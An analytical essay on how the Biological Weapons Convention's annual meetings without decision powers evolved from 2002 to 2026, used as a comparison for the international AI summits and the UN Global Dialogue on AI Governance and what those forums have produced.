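# The Biological Weapons Convention's meetings of 2003–2020 as a warning for AI summits

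## How the Biological Weapons Convention came to hold meetings without decisions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and had 179 member states by the end of 2017. It has no inspectors and no procedure for checking compliance, and an attempt to add such a procedure collapsed in 2001. From 2003 until 2021, with some gaps, members met in Geneva to discuss set topics without negotiating anything. Diplomats call these meetings the intersessional process because they fall between the Review Conferences, where members assess the treaty roughly every five years.

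Governments now also meet regularly about artificial intelligence. A series of international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. To judge whether these forums are repeating the BWC's experience, we first need to know why its members settled for meetings without decisions.

### A ban without verification

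Under Article I of the treaty, each member undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Article III forbids helping anyone else to do so, and Article IV obliges members to enforce the bans at home. Because the prohibition depends on purpose, an inspector could not tell from a culture of anthrax bacteria alone whether it was held lawfully for vaccine work or unlawfully for a weapons programme.

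The convention's lack of verification dates from its drafting. Britain proposed a text in 1969. Tucker recounts in *Biological Weapons Breakdown* that the United States and the Soviet Union then reworked it between themselves, dropped the formal verification provisions and left complaints to the UN Security Council, where each could veto an inquiry into its own conduct. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk raised suspicions that Moscow was breaking the treaty, and senior defectors later confirmed them. In response, the members agreed to exchange data each year on high-containment laboratories and disease outbreaks, but only a minority did so regularly.

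A more ambitious attempt began in the 1990s. Government experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and a special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, a forum open to every member, to negotiate a legally binding supplement to the treaty, called a protocol. The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) lists the four parts of its mandate: measures to promote compliance, the existing data exchanges, definitions of terms, and peaceful scientific cooperation under Article X. Western states cared mainly about compliance. Russia had insisted on definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, on cooperation. Ward was deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001 and writes as a partisan, but the mandate does seem to combine what each bloc required to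 take part. The group worked by consensus, so any participating state could block agreement.

By early 2001 the draft was 343 pages long, and many pages were full of brackets around disputed wording. In March the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced the disputed passages with his own compromises. His 218-page text would have required members to declare certain facilities and biodefence programmes, and to accept visits to declared sites and investigations into suspected production or use of weapons. A new international organisation would have overseen these measures. Tucker, reviewing a history of the talks by Jez Littlewood, a former member of their secretariat, calls the routine visits weak and the investigations surprisingly robust.

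### The collapse of 2001

On 25 July 2001 the US ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the draft protocol "even with changes". His reasoning, given in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), rests on a comparison with chemical weapons. Factories that make chemical weapon precursors are few and recognisable, so inspectors can list them all and visit each one regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Members would have declared a nearly arbitrary selection of their sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. The visits could also have exposed commercial secrets and biodefence work.

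Tucker answers that the protocol never aimed at verification in such a strict sense, and that the United States itself had kept the word "verification" out of the negotiations. The United States would have received at most seven visits a year, each subject to its approval. These limits address much of the worry about secrets but less of the worry about numbers, since seven visits would impose little burden but also provide only a small sample.

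Only the United States rejected the text outright that summer, but other governments disliked it too. On 4 May a group including China, Iran and Pakistan had called for a return to the old bracketed draft. Russia wanted fixed quantities of pathogens below which a facility would count as compliant, which Ward suspects was meant to shelter an illicit programme. In July, by Littlewood's count, 28 states were asking for 87 changes to the chairman's text, some of them contradictory. Littlewood concludes that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia condemned the US decision in public and welcomed it in private.

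Once the United States had rejected the chairman's text, no other state that opposed it had to press an objection. China and India joined the non-aligned statement but made no public comment of their own (Rissanen, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*). By November, China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan, which had all resisted the text that spring, were among the states most eager to resume talks (Rissanen 2001, *Calm After the Storm*).

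Ward thinks the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American rejection. Tucker leaves open whether they could have finished that August, but believes that with American support the opponents could not have blocked the text outright. His view must assume that isolated governments would have given in to pressure, because the consensus rule entitled any one of them to hold out. The delegates could not even agree on a report of their own proceedings. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, they were divided over whether the report should blame the United States, even indirectly.

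The Fifth Review Conference opened on 19 November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks and amid alarm over letters containing anthrax. Yearly meetings had wide support. Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and South Korea argued for more frequent contact, partly because biotechnology was moving too fast for a review every five years. On 7 December, less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the US delegation offered a trade. Members would meet annually and could set up expert groups that could not "negotiate measures", and in return the conference would end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Rissanen's *Anger After The Ambush* describes general shock, with European Union delegates reportedly boycotting the Western caucus. No other government wanted the mandate ended, and the conference adjourned for eleven months.

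American officials gave a different account. John Bolton, who led the delegation, said that the last day is "when you negotiate". *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports a State Department official's claim that a quarrel over how to mention treaty violations would have blocked the final document anyway. Rissanen, writing from the conference, reported encouraging progress on that wording during the day, which fits poorly with the official's claim. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate survived, and Ward noted in 2004 that the group still existed in law, although it had not met since August 2001.

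### The bargain of November 2002

Before the conference resumed, the United States hardened its position and now wanted no BWC meetings until 2006. *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference* (Boyd 2002) reported that one US official had first proposed a resumed session of ten minutes. Tóth, also president of the Review Conference, drafted a one-page decision that Washington could tolerate. Its topics drew heavily on a list that the United States had put forward a year earlier (Meier, *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC*). Western governments presented the page as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the conference never debated it in open session. India, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico and Cuba were among those that objected. The critics held out for four days, and the members adopted the decision on 14 November 2002.

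It has five clauses, which the Biological Weapons Convention's *Final Document* (2002) lists as follows.

- **Clause (a)** provides for three yearly meetings of the member states, one week each, starting in 2003. Their purpose is to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on five topics: national laws to enforce the treaty, including criminal penalties; national control of dangerous microbes and toxins; international capacity to investigate and respond to alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks; surveillance of infectious disease; and codes of conduct for scientists.
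- **Clause (b)** requires all meetings to reach "any conclusions or results by consensus".
- **Clause (c)** adds a two-week meeting of experts to prepare each meeting of states. It assigns laws and control of pathogens to 2003, alleged attacks and disease surveillance to 2004, and codes of conduct to 2005. The chair passes from the Eastern Group to the non-aligned states and then to the Western Group.
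- **Clause (d)** confines the experts to "factual reports describing their work".
- **Clause (e)** leaves it to the Sixth Review Conference, due by the end of 2006, to consider the results and decide on any further action.

Clause (b) was stricter than the rule for Review Conferences because it gave the new meetings no way to vote if consensus failed. A Review Conference also seeks consensus, but as a last resort its rules of procedure allow a two-thirds majority to decide a matter of substance, after a 48-hour delay for further talks.

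Two months later, Sims (2003) examined the gaps in the text in *The New Multilateral Approach for the BTWC* (an alternative abbreviation for the treaty). The largest concerned the status of "conclusions or results". Notes attached to the British foreign secretary's statement explained the phrase as a power "to take decisions". Sims, an international relations scholar at the London School of Economics, thought the yearly conclusions were unlikely to rank with the final declarations of Review Conferences, which count as politically binding commitments, because clause (e) reserved further action for 2006. He did expect the conclusions to carry at least a "provisional authority" until then. The 2002 conference had also adopted no final declaration, so the conclusions would have no recent common position to build on. The decision didn't explain how the experts' factual reports would turn into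 conclusions, or who would supply the first draft.

The process clearly excluded negotiation. Sims wrote that the American insistence on this was "itself non-negotiable". He also expected Washington to treat the nine weeks of meetings over three years as a ceiling and to refuse any follow-up on a topic before 2006. The blocs nonetheless interpreted the text differently from the day they adopted it. The Western Group called it clear and self-explanatory. The Non-Aligned Movement found "many ambiguities" in it and added that the members, as masters of their own fate, could decide on further work at any time. That was surely right legally, but in practice further work needed the same consensus, and the dispute over what the meetings could decide outlasted the first programme.

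### One year from start to finish

The 2003 round, for example, covered national laws and the security of pathogens. Eighty-three states attended the Meeting of Experts from 18 to 29 August. They heard 16 national overviews and 37 presentations on legislation in the first week, and 14 overviews and 36 presentations on pathogen security in the second. They also submitted 66 working papers over the two weeks.

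Pearson and Sims had urged the experts to begin identifying points of agreement, because a one-week meeting of governments would have little time to find them. The experts instead produced a four-page procedural report and a 172-page annex of statements in their original languages, with transcripts of the English interpretation (Pearson and Sims, 2003, *Preparing for the First Meeting of the States Parties*). The annex left out the working papers and did not match contributions to agenda items. It complied with the letter of clause (d) but gave the governments no draft to work on.

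Pearson and Sims proposed that national laws carry penalties, apply to a country's nationals abroad, cover companies as well as individuals and require licences for sensitive exports. Governments would register every facility that held listed pathogens and screen the people who worked there. From 2004, each government would report on the review of its own laws so that the 2006 Review Conference could judge the effect.

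The Meeting of States Parties met from 10 to 14 November, with 92 of the 151 members present. After "intensive and often difficult discussions", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *BWC Meeting Adopts Minimal Report* (2003), it adopted a short text in which the members agreed "on the value of" three things: reviewing national laws and, "where necessary", enacting or updating them; cooperation between countries with different legal systems, where states able to help others "may wish to" do so; and recognising the need for comprehensive national measures to secure collections of pathogens. The text contains no list of what a law should cover, no register of facilities and no duty to report, and governments without a biological weapons law agreed only that having one would be valuable.

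The 2005 round on codes of conduct ended in similar language. The members recognised that codes scientists adopt voluntarily "can support" the treaty's aims (quoted in Kelle 2011, *The BWC Intersessional Process*).

### Four programmes, and one that nearly failed

The Review Conferences of 2006 and 2011 renewed the arrangement but changed its topics and length, and a meeting in December 2017 agreed on the last programme.

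| Programme | Topics | Time each year | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 2003: national laws; security of pathogens. 2004: response to alleged attacks; disease surveillance. 2005: codes of conduct | Experts two weeks, states one week | One or two topics a year |
| 2007–2010 | 2007: national implementation; regional cooperation. 2008: biosafety and biosecurity; oversight, education and codes of conduct. 2009: building capacity against disease. 2010: assistance after alleged use | Experts one week, states one week | Same two stages, now with a small permanent secretariat |
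| 2012–2015 | Every year: cooperation and assistance; science and technology; national implementation. 2012–2013: data exchanges. 2014–2015: help for a state under attack | Experts one week, states one week | Standing topics return each year |
| 2018–2020 | Cooperation and assistance; science and technology; national implementation; assistance, response and preparedness; institutional strengthening | Experts eight days, states four days | Five separate Meetings of Experts |

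The 2006 Review Conference created the convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which had three staff in 2017. The members had scaled down their meetings after the protocol talks. According to the unit's figures, reproduced in Hart's *Biological arms control*, a year of meetings in 2003–2005 cost about $543,000, while the Ad Hoc Group had cost $2.9 million in 2000. The purpose of the meetings hardly changed, and in 2018 the members were still meeting to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action".

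The arrangement almost lapsed in 2016. At the Eighth Review Conference that November, Iran insisted that members return to negotiating a verification protocol. *BWC Talks Score Surprise Success* (Mackby, 2018) reports that China and other non-aligned states also favoured this but did not make it a condition for further yearly meetings. Because the conference decided by consensus, Iran's condition was enough to block agreement on a programme for those meetings. Members agreed only to meet annually and to try again to settle a programme at the first meeting, in December 2017.

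Few governments expected that attempt to succeed. A joint paper from Russia, Britain and the United States helped. These three governments are the treaty's depositaries, and they had not submitted a paper together for more than ten years. They proposed working groups on four subjects and up to 15 days of meetings a year. On the third day of five, governments still had not agreed, and the Russian representative warned that failure would mean no tangible work for three years. The chairman, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, secured a deal by the end of the week. The deal allowed 12 days of meetings a year and added a fifth group, on institutional strengthening, which could consider "possible additional legal measures". That wording let supporters of a protocol raise the subject without committing anyone to negotiate one.

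Hart writes that the new programme had "no decision-making authority" and continued the status quo. The limits loosened slightly at the experts' stage, where the 2018 agenda for the institutional group provided for a factual report "including possible outcomes", according to the Biological Weapons Convention's *Report of the 2018 Meeting of Experts on institutional strengthening* (2018). The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the programme's last round by a year. The experts met from 30 August to 8 September 2021 and the states from 22 to 25 November.

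## Did the meetings strengthen the convention? Critics and defenders

The yearly meetings kept the BWC's members in contact after 2001 and brought out much information about national laws, but governments seldom agreed on joint action. Critics and defenders largely accept this description but disagree about what to compare the meetings with. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who joined Kelle in a written debate on the subject in 2011, thought the process "a definite success" if its aim in 2002 was to keep governments talking while they looked for common ground, but his judgment was "ambivalent" if the aim was to add something to the treaty.

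### The case against the meetings

Kelle called the arrangement a "mandate for self-limitation". The meetings of 2003–2005 reviewed existing duties, such as passing national laws, but added no new ones, as the protocol would have done. Nobody defined the terms "common understanding" and "effective action" in their mandate. Kelle still concluded that the meetings had strengthened the regime, to the extent that governments' reports on their own laws made it easier for outsiders to judge whether they were complying.

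Zanders changed his mind more than once. In 2005 he repeatedly dismissed the process as *Beschäftigungstherapie* (occupational therapy). By 2011 he regarded comparisons with the protocol as nostalgia for a Cold War ambition and credited the second programme with drawing in new partners. Ten years later, in The Trench's *Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…*, he called the treaty's development "glacial". Members could take substantive decisions only every five years, and each Review Conference could undo what the previous one had agreed. The secretariat also needed a new mandate each time.

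The last programme gave the critics their best evidence. In August 2018 governments submitted 48 working papers to the five expert meetings, and each chair then wrote a paper of proposals. The Meeting of States Parties that December summed up the experts' work in one sentence, which began "No consensus was reached on the deliberations including any possible outcomes". *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, Lentzos's chapter in the SIPRI Yearbook, cites Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006. Guthrie held Iran responsible for the lack of consensus and said that governments that often side with it, including China and Russia, were visibly frustrated.

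Lentzos thought this outcome had slowed an already slow evolution "to a near standstill", but her complaint goes well beyond Iran. She argued that governments usually reach consensus by finding wording obscure enough to hide a disagreement or by reusing old wording. Searching for such wording takes time that they could spend on science or compliance. She proposed a report that would highlight agreed recommendations but also list the others, labelled as lacking consensus.

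The 2019 meetings went no better. The chairs wrote no proposals, because those of 2018 had been contentious, and the number of working papers fell to 30. The one-day meeting on national implementation ran out of time before reaching three of its five topics. In December members adopted the same sentence again. Lentzos recounts in the next yearbook's chapter, also titled *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, that the United States said it could not agree to anything that came from a Russian draft. Russia then objected to a paragraph mentioning the chair's plan for carrying the experts' ideas forward to the next Review Conference, and the members deleted the paragraph.

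Lentzos also lists subjects on which broad agreement was emerging by then, including guidelines for a country requesting help after an attack, a database of offers of help, and some form of science review. The experts were therefore finding common ground that governments then failed to record at the second stage.

Littlewood's *Potential outcomes of the Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2021) judged that the format had "diminishing value", with more issues to discuss, less time and little effective action. He called twelve days and about $1.5 million a year "unequal to the challenge". He expected governments that wanted more to act outside the treaty, and thought they might create rival systems of export control. He blamed the format only in part, because every programme needed consensus and so, in his view, marked the limit of what the members collectively wanted. If he is right, a better-designed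 meeting would have helped only a little.

### The case for the meetings

Defenders start from the choice of topics. Amelia Broodryk, then a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, offered a southern perspective in the debate with Kelle. She argued that the subjects diplomats considered uncontentious, such as national laws and technical cooperation, mattered most to developing countries. The meetings allowed those countries to explain what they needed, and their scientists and campaigners met counterparts from richer countries and later worked with them elsewhere. Broodryk added that few developing countries took an active part, because they lacked money, staff and awareness, and she wanted a new approach after 2011.

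The meetings also brought in new participants. The World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health joined the discussions in 2004. By 2011, according to Zanders, Interpol, the World Customs Organization, companies and research institutes had also attended. He argued that preventing biological weapons no longer depended on a single treaty, and that these overlapping networks might become a model for disarmament. But he noted that the organisations had different memberships and bureaucratic interests, which could keep them from working together.

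Records of attendance, presentations and working papers leave little doubt that governments shared information and that new organisations took part. The meetings' effect on how governments behaved is harder to establish. Kelle, for example, gives no count of the laws that governments passed because of the meetings. The yearly data exchange offers a better measure. Around 40 per cent of members took part in 2018, and half did in 2021, a record according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Consideration of the remaining Meetings of Experts* (2021). But the exchange began in 1986, before the meetings, and the secretariat had recently opened an online submission system with German and EU funding. The meetings may have encouraged the increase, but so may the new system, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

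The defenders' largest claim is that the meetings kept the treaty alive after 2001. This depends on a guess, though a reasonable one, about what would have happened without them. Until 1991 members had not met regularly between Review Conferences, and in 2002 the United States wanted no meetings for four years. Members had no prospect of agreeing to return to the protocol, so without the meetings they would probably not have met until the next Review Conference.

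Critics, in turn, can guess that the meetings made stagnation comfortable. Littlewood describes their appeal in these terms, saying they were familiar and cheap, created no new obligations, and left every government free to promote the approach it preferred. Neither this guess nor the defenders' can be tested, though the American position in 2002 makes the defenders' guess more plausible for the early years than for the later ones.

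### A body to review science, 2018–2026

Article XII requires Review Conferences to take account of new science, which in practice meant a brief review every five years. Many governments thought this was too slow for modern biology and wanted a permanent body to do the work, but the proposal stalled. The disagreement began before the intersessional process. The 2001 protocol text deferred the decision on a scientific advisory board, which The Trench takes as a sign that the negotiators never came close to consensus on having one.

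In August 2018 the experts spent two days on science and technology, with genome editing as the main theme. Their Brazilian chair, Pedro Luiz Dalcero, found agreement that members should keep considering new technology. He thought risk assessment and a voluntary code of conduct were most likely to produce a result at the next Review Conference. He also did not rule out separate working groups, but the December report included none of this.

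The experts discussed the proposal more directly in 2019. Most delegations wanted a new meeting format or a dedicated body, according to an account by Guthrie that Lentzos quotes, while Iran was sceptical of "anything new". But the supporters disagreed about the body's mandate, composition, funding and name. In December the governments again recorded no consensus.

The Ninth Review Conference took up the idea in late 2022. Negotiators kept removing detail from the text during the final week, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The conference ultimately decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism for reviewing science, and instructed a new Working Group to recommend how. *What's Next?* (2023), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says the science proposal survived "only in a far weaker form". The conference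 made a matching decision about a mechanism for technical cooperation, which developing countries wanted.

The Working Group, which replaced the Meetings of Experts and is open to all members, settled much of the design. Some governments had wanted a small expert board and others a body open to everyone. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) describes a draft that combined the two, with an advisory group open to all members, a subcommittee of up to 30, and temporary groups for particular technologies. Littlewood and Lentzos thought the Working Group could recommend both mechanisms early in 2025.

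By then many governments wanted a Special Conference in 2025 to adopt them. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia halted this plan by interpreting the Working Group's mandate in a way that the plan's supporters did not share. Thirty-nine governments set out their own interpretation in a joint paper, but the plan went no further.

Negotiators added detail to the text in August 2026. A review group would report to members every year and give each Review Conference a five-year compilation, and the experts would serve as individuals. Delegations had still not agreed on the role of consensus, or on what to do about an expert who failed to declare a conflict of interest, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The body still did not exist on 7 December 2026. That day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Working Group that the convention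 lacked any permanent means of assessing science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Would decision powers have helped?

Some governments wanted to strengthen the process by letting the yearly Meeting of States Parties make decisions. New Zealand, the Latin American states and the European Union supported this at the 2006 Review Conference. The United States, Germany and South Africa supported it in December 2010, as did Canada on behalf of seven countries including Japan and Australia. This was a change for the United States, which eight years earlier had insisted on meetings that could not negotiate. India was less supportive in both 2006 and 2010, and The Trench describes Iran as a consistent opponent.

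In September 2021 Britain revived the question of whether intersessional meetings should have the power to take decisions. Its paper described a "significant pattern of decision making" at earlier meetings and argued that this power would let members adapt a programme to events. Other delegations answered that only a Review Conference could take substantive decisions. They relied on a reading of Article XII that CBW Events' *MX5 on institutional strengthening* (2021) calls contested. At the Meeting of States Parties that November, many governments again supported giving the meetings this power and others objected, but the BioWeapons Prevention Project heard nobody suggest that the existing institutions were satisfactory.

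The objection based on Article XII seems legally weak. The article provides for only one conference, five years after the treaty's entry into force. Members chose to hold all the later conferences, which became the highest authority by default. The article therefore does not seem to reserve any powers to them. The objectors have a stronger argument in the 2002 mandate, which expressly left further action to the next Review Conference.

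The meetings' record supports Britain's side, at least on administrative matters. The 2017 meeting settled a three-year programme, though the Review Conference had asked it to. In 2018 the Meeting of States Parties agreed on nothing about the experts' proposals, but it did decide to create a fund to cover the treaty's bills when members paid late. By November 2019 China, France, Germany, Russia and Britain had paid in about $277,000, and the secretariat could offer its staff longer contracts. That decision produced one of the clearest practical results of any of the yearly meetings.

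But the consensus rule would have limited what wider powers could achieve. The 2018 meeting could already record conclusions, but Iran would not accept even a summary. In 2019 American and Russian objections had the same effect. The Special Conference proposed for 2025 could have adopted the science mechanism, but Russia kept it from being called. In all three cases, the governments that objected could have blocked a decision just as easily.

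The powers would have saved time when everyone agreed. That has some value when the next opportunity may be five years away. In August 2026 the Working Group's chair warned that a badly designed agreement might have to wait until the 2032 Review Conference to take effect.

Majority voting would be a larger change. The annual conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention can vote, so one government cannot stop its routine work. BWC members could give their own meetings that power only by consensus, and they have shown little interest in doing so. Review Conferences may vote as a last resort, but Lentzos notes that they have adopted every final document since 1980 by consensus.

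### What the Working Group has produced

Littlewood had set out four possible outcomes for the 2022 Review Conference: no further meetings for the time being, continuing the old meetings, working groups with a stronger mandate, or negotiations. He thought continuing the old meetings was the most likely outcome. Members instead created a group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures", and included compliance and verification among its seven subjects.

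It is unclear how much credit the earlier meetings deserve for this. Since 2018 governments had been able to raise legal measures at one of the five expert meetings, which may have sustained interest in the subject. Littlewood and Lentzos emphasise outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 accusation, rejected by the UN Security Council, that the United States and Ukraine were developing biological weapons.

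The group planned 60 days of work, 15 a year from 2023 to 2026. It assigned ten days to compliance and verification, and eight each to cooperation and to science. Halfway through, Littlewood and Lentzos saw three approaches among the states. China, Iran and Russia wanted one legally binding treaty modelled on the old protocol. Britain, the United States and the EU opposed a single instrument but would consider specific legal duties, such as making the data exchange compulsory. A large and varied set of states in between was willing to work on whatever could win support, and wrote joint papers with members of different old blocs.

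The United States and six co-sponsors made the boldest proposal in November 2024, outlining a permanent organisation whose work could include familiarisation visits to the highest-security laboratories. Littlewood and Lentzos considered it more concrete than anything governments had put forward for over two decades. Governments held no substantive discussions at the yearly Meetings of States Parties in 2023 or 2024.

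The Review Conference had encouraged the BWC Working Group to finish by the end of 2025, and the group's chair submitted its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for adoption that December. Members decided to continue into 2026. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), the Russian delegation described the discussion at the February session as only a "first reading" of the text, which the chair firmly rejected.

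By late August the group had used 55 of its 60 days, and delegations had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks. They were further from agreement than that figure suggests, because everything in the draft is provisional until members adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted informally.

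The chair also set aside three of the hardest subjects: the use of consensus in the new bodies, the functions of the annual Meeting of States Parties, and economic sanctions. The draft would create another open-ended working group to discuss verification. Delegates agreed on most of the subjects the group could discuss, but at that session they were still arguing over whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding.

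CBW Events reports that the great majority of delegations support the draft's direction, but that Iran and Russia have objected. The United States has also held out, once on its own, over wording on the selection of experts. Littlewood foresaw this difficulty in 2021, when he wrote that any demand for a final report by consensus "severely limits" the value of a working group.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, said in August that he remained optimistic. He also warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and members would be back where they stood in 2021 (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish the report. The report's contents would then go as recommendations to the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027,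 where members must again reach consensus.

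## What the AI summits and the UN dialogue can decide, and what they have produced

The AI summit series has no treaty, no formal membership and no permanent secretariat. One government at a time hosts a meeting, chooses its name and agenda, and leads the drafting of a declaration that other governments may sign. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. A signature creates no legal duty, and no official body checks what the signatories do afterwards. The UN's Global Dialogue has a written mandate and is open to all 193 UN members, but it cannot adopt rules either.

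### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, to develop policies suited to their own circumstances and to meet again. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead an international review of the evidence.

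At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, though not China, said they would develop proposals for common thresholds of severe risk before the next summit. The Paris summit adopted no such thresholds, but a plan to link the new national institutes in a network went ahead. The Star Tribune reported at the time that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had already set up institutes.

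At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved from safety towards access and investment. France launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with $400 million in initial commitments. Sixty-one signatories, including China, India and the African Union, endorsed a declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while JD Vance, the US vice president, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech.

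Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China and Russia, probably partly because of its wording. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It covers seven areas, and in each one the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" an initiative described as voluntary, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a collection of tools for building trustworthy systems. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The text sets no deadlines and requires no reports.

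Official counts of the endorsements vary because governments kept joining. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. The list published with the text has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, later put the figure at 91. Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also describes a $200 billion boost from the meeting, but that money did not depend on anything in the declaration. Switzerland has said it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

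### What outlasted the summits

The Seoul company commitments were the most specific promises from any of the four summits. Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, IBM and xAI were among the signatories, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep its risk below that level.

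In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluation group METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because each one sets its own thresholds. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing full safety information at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the commitments did not provide for a monitor.

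The national institutes have survived changes of government and of name. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that CAISI made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. But its future role is uncertain. A presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme, led by the Treasury and two security agencies, under which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's evaluations.

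Bengio's review became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed before the Paris and New Delhi summits. In July 2026, participants in Tanner and colleagues' research forum discussed that summer's AI meetings under a rule of anonymity. They saw growing agreement across international forums about which risks matter, including biosecurity, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. They attributed this partly to Bengio's report and partly to a newer one by the UN Scientific Panel.

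The summits have therefore produced some lasting results, most of which began at the first two meetings. These results also depended on willing governments and companies, which could act without waiting for everyone else to agree. For example, CAISI's testing agreements with five American companies did not require a summit declaration.

### The mandate of the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), establishes the Dialogue as a platform "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue covers subjects ranging from safe AI systems and human rights to open-source software and the needs of developing countries, but not military uses of AI.

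The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event. For each session, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The summary is the only outcome the resolution provides for the first session, and the resolution includes no step for governments to approve it.

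The co-chairs of the second session have the harder task of holding consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The BWC's 2002 mandate used a similar phrase. The resolution does not define a common understanding or specify how governments would adopt one. Any result would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for the Dialogue.

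Although the resolution describes the Dialogue as annual, it schedules only two sessions, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly may then decide at a review whether to continue the Dialogue. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the review will take place in September 2027, four months after the New York session. The Dialogue has no budget of its own. The UN must support it from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments and other donors to pay for participants from developing countries.

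### The Geneva session of July 2026

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. Six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that in these, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first.

In the speeches, a White House adviser representing the United States emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the European Commission's representative wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compared the written statements. It found explicit appeals to international human rights law in those from the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights in those from Japan,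 Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It also found very little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

Accounts of the attendance differ considerably:

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers on the opening day | More than 4,000 | Not given |
| EJIL: Talk! | More than 4,200 | Nearly 170 |
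| The EU's diplomatic service | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |
| Co-chairs' summary | More than 3,000 | 163 |

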